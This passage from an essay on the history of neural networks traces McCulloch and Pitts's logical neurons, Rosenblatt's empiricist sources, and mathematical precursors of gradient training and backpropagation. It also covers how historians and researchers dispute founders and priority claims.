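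### Logic and the network of 1943

Standard histories of modern neural networks start with McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 network, which did not come out of a theory of learning. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces it to philosophy, logic and a small group of mathematical biologists in Chicago.

The psychiatrist Warren McCulloch had wanted since his student days to know what a number is, "that a man may know it", and what a man is, that he may know a number. In the 1920s he tried to invent a smallest mental event, which he called a psychon. It would either happen or not, would happen only if its cause had happened, and would pass this on to later psychons, which could combine into more complicated statements. By about 1929 he had noticed that nerve impulses are also all-or-none. Psychons are atoms of the mind, as simple ideas were for Hume, but they are joined by implication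 rather than by association.

Walter Pitts had the mathematics that McCulloch lacked. According to his friend Jerome Lettvin, Pitts was twelve when he hid from a gang in a public library, spent three days reading Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and wrote to Russell about its mistakes. Around 1940 he joined the group of Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had turned to biology after noticing that droplets divide somewhat as cells do. Rashevsky described nerves with differential equations, which McCulloch and Pitts replaced with logic.

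In McCulloch and Pitts's diagrams, a neuron fires if it receives signals through two excitatory contacts at once. If neurons 1 and 2 each make two contacts with neuron 3, either can make it fire, so neuron 3 firing means "1 or 2". If each makes only one contact, neuron 3 fires only when both do, which means "1 and 2". Other contacts prevent firing and stand for "not". Bain's cell X, which needed both of its fibres, was in effect an "and". But Bain wanted to know whether the brain has room for everything a person learns, while McCulloch and Pitts wanted to know what a network of such cells can compute.

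In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a network's connections never change. They knew that learning alters real nerve cells, but argued that for their purposes a network that learns could be replaced with an equivalent fixed one. They thus set aside the question associationists tried to answer, which was how experience forms connections. Abraham points out that they cited only mathematicians and logicians.

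McCulloch had certainly encountered associationism. Abraham describes it as the background to research on which parts of the brain do what. McCulloch did such research in the 1930s, dabbing strychnine on one spot of a monkey's cortex and recording where else electrical spikes appeared. In 1936 he attended a seminar that Hull ran at Yale. None of this is visible in the design of the 1943 network.

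### What Rosenblatt said of his sources

The perceptron is different because Frank Rosenblatt named the tradition he belonged to. In his 1958 article on it, he distinguished two views of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images of what it has sensed. In the second, which he traced to British empiricism, it stores no images and only forms new connections between centres of activity. He gave Hebb's cell assemblies and an idea of Hull's as recent versions of the second view, and called his own position empiricist, or "connectionist".

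Rosenblatt credited Hebb with making a bridge between biology and psychology plausible, but thought Hebb had never produced a model that could predict behaviour. He believed the perceptron was the first to complete the bridge. He also argued, against the successors of McCulloch and Pitts, that symbolic logic was the wrong language for brains, whose wiring is partly random and known only in outline, and he used probability theory instead.

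His other acknowledged source, more surprisingly, is *The Sensory Order* (1952), a work of psychology by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had drafted its main idea as a student in 1920. Hayek proposed that a sensation's quality, such as redness or sourness, comes from the connections that experience has formed between its nerve impulse and others. In his view, the brain therefore classifies things in the act of sensing them. Hayek remarked in his preface that Hebb's similar book had appeared when his own was almost finished.

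Rosenblatt is the clearest case of an associationist influence on the design of a neural network, since he named the tradition and cited its recent authors. He took from it the general picture that knowledge lies in connections which experience changes. But his best-known training procedure was not Hebb's. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) describes the perceptron as learning only when it made a mistake about the desired output. Its units were an improved version of McCulloch and Pitts's. A genealogy that traced Rosenblatt's work to a single line of ancestors would therefore be wrong.

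### Astronomers, rockets and magnets

Gradient training comes mostly from mathematics. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, traces this history in his *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). He starts with the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 and Carl Friedrich Gauss said he had been using for years. Astronomers needed it to fit an orbit to observations that did not quite agree.

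Suppose that an input of 1 went with an output of 2, and an input of 2 with an output of 3. No single weight fits both. The weight with the smallest total squared error is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 3) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

The Widrow-Hoff rule reaches the same answer in steps. If it starts from 0, uses both observations at each step and has a rate of 0.1, the weight goes to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and keeps approaching 1.6. Schmidhuber therefore calls the method of 1805 a linear neural network in all but name. In 1847, Augustin-Louis Cauchy described the procedure of moving downhill on the error in small steps.

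Backpropagation has a counterpart in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a method for improving flight paths. The direction of a rocket's thrust at each moment affects the rest of the flight, so Kelley worked backwards from the end, finding how much a small change at each earlier moment would alter the result. Backpropagation follows the same procedure, with layers of a network in place of moments in the flight, to assign each weight its share of the error. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published an efficient general form of the procedure in his master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in a calculation.

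These ancestors match the mechanism far better than any associationist does, but they raise the same question about influence. The Widrow-Hoff rule plausibly descends from least squares, since engineers still call it the "least mean squares" rule. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, however, seem to have worked out backpropagation for themselves, without drawing on Linnainmaa's thesis. Linnainmaa would then be a precursor in the sense Canguilhem disliked, someone who was working on a different question and whose answer turned out to fit. Unlike with Aristotle, though, anyone can check the fit line by line.

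Statistical physics is the third source that the long genealogy omits. It explains the behaviour of matter by the average behaviour of very many particles. The neuroscientist Jack Cowan, who knew many of the pioneers, includes analogies with magnetic materials in *Neural Networks: The Early Days*, a survey of research from 1943 to 1968. Work of this kind therefore began well before Hopfield gave his network an energy in 1982. The Boltzmann machine then borrowed a nineteenth-century law, due to Ludwig Boltzmann, according to which a system in contact with heat is found in a given state with a probability that depends on the state's energy:

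probability ∝ *e*^(−energy ÷ temperature)

In the four-unit network described earlier, the stored pattern had an energy of −6 and the faulty one an energy of 0. At a temperature of 1, the stored pattern is about 400 (*e*⁶) times as likely as the faulty one. At a temperature of 6, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Language models use a formula of the same form to turn their scores for possible next words into probabilities, and developers call the setting that controls how random the choice is the "temperature". Image generators that remove noise step by step also have a documented origin in physics. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, taking the idea from the way ink spreads through water.

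### What people do with a pedigree

A quarrel in nineteenth-century physiology shows how important the choice of a founder can be. In 1858 a professor at Olmütz named Jeitteles claimed that the Czech physiologist George Prochaska had founded the theory of the reflex, before the Englishman Marshall Hall and the German Johannes Müller. Emil Du Bois-Reymond, Müller's successor in Berlin, replied the same year in a memorial address for Müller, saying that Descartes had described the reflex correctly a century and a half before Prochaska.

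Canguilhem found that Descartes had used the words "reflected spirits" once, for a kind of behaviour that is not strictly a reflex. Du Bois-Reymond had several reasons to credit Descartes with discovering the reflex anyway. Denying that Prochaska was first protected Müller's reputation. Descartes was a more distinguished founder, and his view of animals as machines suited Du Bois-Reymond's own philosophy. The choice also belittled Prochaska, a Czech patriot. Later historians repeated the claim without knowing how it had started.

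Wang and Raj's table of neural network milestones begins with Aristotle, which lends dignity to a young branch of engineering by making it look like the latest stage of an ancient inquiry. The entry would have this effect even if everything it says about him were wrong. Coleridge and Hamilton had earlier called Aristotle the founder of associationism in a similar spirit.

Critics use genealogies to discredit neural networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did when they invoked Hume and Berkeley. In 1988 Seymour Papert, who had written a famous critique of perceptrons with Minsky, called connectionism "behaviorism in computer's clothing". Walker shows that the label does not fit, because radical behaviourists such as John B. Watson thought psychologists should study only what they can observe and did not want to explain thought by processes in the brain. In Walker's view, Papert really objected to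 the networks' empiricism. In any case, the networks' resemblance to a discredited theory did not show which of its faults they shared.

A genealogy can also support a claim to priority. In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton reviewed the field in *Deep Learning*, an article in *Nature*. Schmidhuber published a critique accusing them of citing one another and passing over earlier inventors, including Alexey Ivakhnenko, who was training networks with several layers in Kyiv in 1965. Schmidhuber is not a neutral historian, since his histories also give a prominent place to work from his own laboratory, but he gives dates and publications that readers can check. Even if he is right about who published first, he may be wrong about who learned from whom.

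### Disputes over the recent past

Historians also disagree about the last eighty years, even though documents are plentiful and many of the participants could be interviewed. Berkeley calls the usual account selective and in places misleading. In that account, research on networks and research on symbol-processing programs were rivals from the start, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* ended work on networks in 1969, and Rumelhart, McClelland and their colleagues revived it in 1986. But several leading figures worked on both sides. John von Neumann, whom people associate with conventional computers, wrote at length about how to make a network of unreliable units reliable. Minsky used the phrase "neural nets" in the title of his 1954 dissertation and moved towards symbolic programs only around 1955, at a friend's suggestion. Three years after *Perceptrons* appeared, he published a proof that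 neural networks can simulate any machine with a finite number of states.

Berkeley thinks the hostility is mostly recent. He attributes it to revivers of neural networks who overstated what Minsky and Papert had said, new converts who made exaggerated claims, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 article, which made it worse. His evidence includes letters from Minsky and Rumelhart, neither of whom saw the two approaches as opposed. Such recollections are useful but not impartial, particularly Minsky's, since the usual account casts him as the villain.

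Margaret Boden's *Mind as Machine* (2006), a two-volume history of cognitive science, supports Berkeley on the early years. She treats the 1943 network as a common ancestor of symbolic AI and connectionism. This makes the long genealogy harder to draw, because a line from Aristotle through Hume to neural networks alone omits symbolic AI, which descends from the same network.

The media and technology scholars Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman make a more sweeping criticism in *Neural Networks* (2024). They find that all the field's own histories, including those in its leading textbook, assume that every setback was due to a lack of computing power, and that more of it will eventually prove that networks are a valid model of both human and machine intelligence. They object that such histories treat the neural network as something waiting to be discovered, when people have built and described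 it differently for different purposes. Rosenblatt himself drew the same perceptron in three ways, and an engineer can equally well write a network as a series of matrices, without mentioning neurons. The three scholars argue that the word "neural" is itself persuasive because it makes an engineered thing look natural.

Dhaliwal and colleagues extend the argument to the neuron. They question the usual account that better microscopes settled the dispute between Golgi, who saw a continuous net, and Ramón y Cajal, who saw separate cells. They see little reason to think that Cajal's images were more accurate than Golgi's, and nobody produced conclusive pictures of the gaps between cells until the 1950s. They attribute Cajal's success partly to his demonstrations abroad and the network of allies he built. If they are right, the theories of the synapse that led to Hebb relied for half a century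 on a structure that nobody had clearly seen.

The criticism is stronger against some parts of the usual story than others. Computing power did matter a great deal, as the participants said, but good performance on a fast computer does not make a network a model of a person. The social history of the neuron does not show that Cajal was wrong, since later images supported him, but it does explain why "brain-like" came to mean a set of separate units joined by adjustable links. Bain and Hebb would have recognised that idea, and it makes their theories look more modern than they would if engineers had described networks only as matrices.
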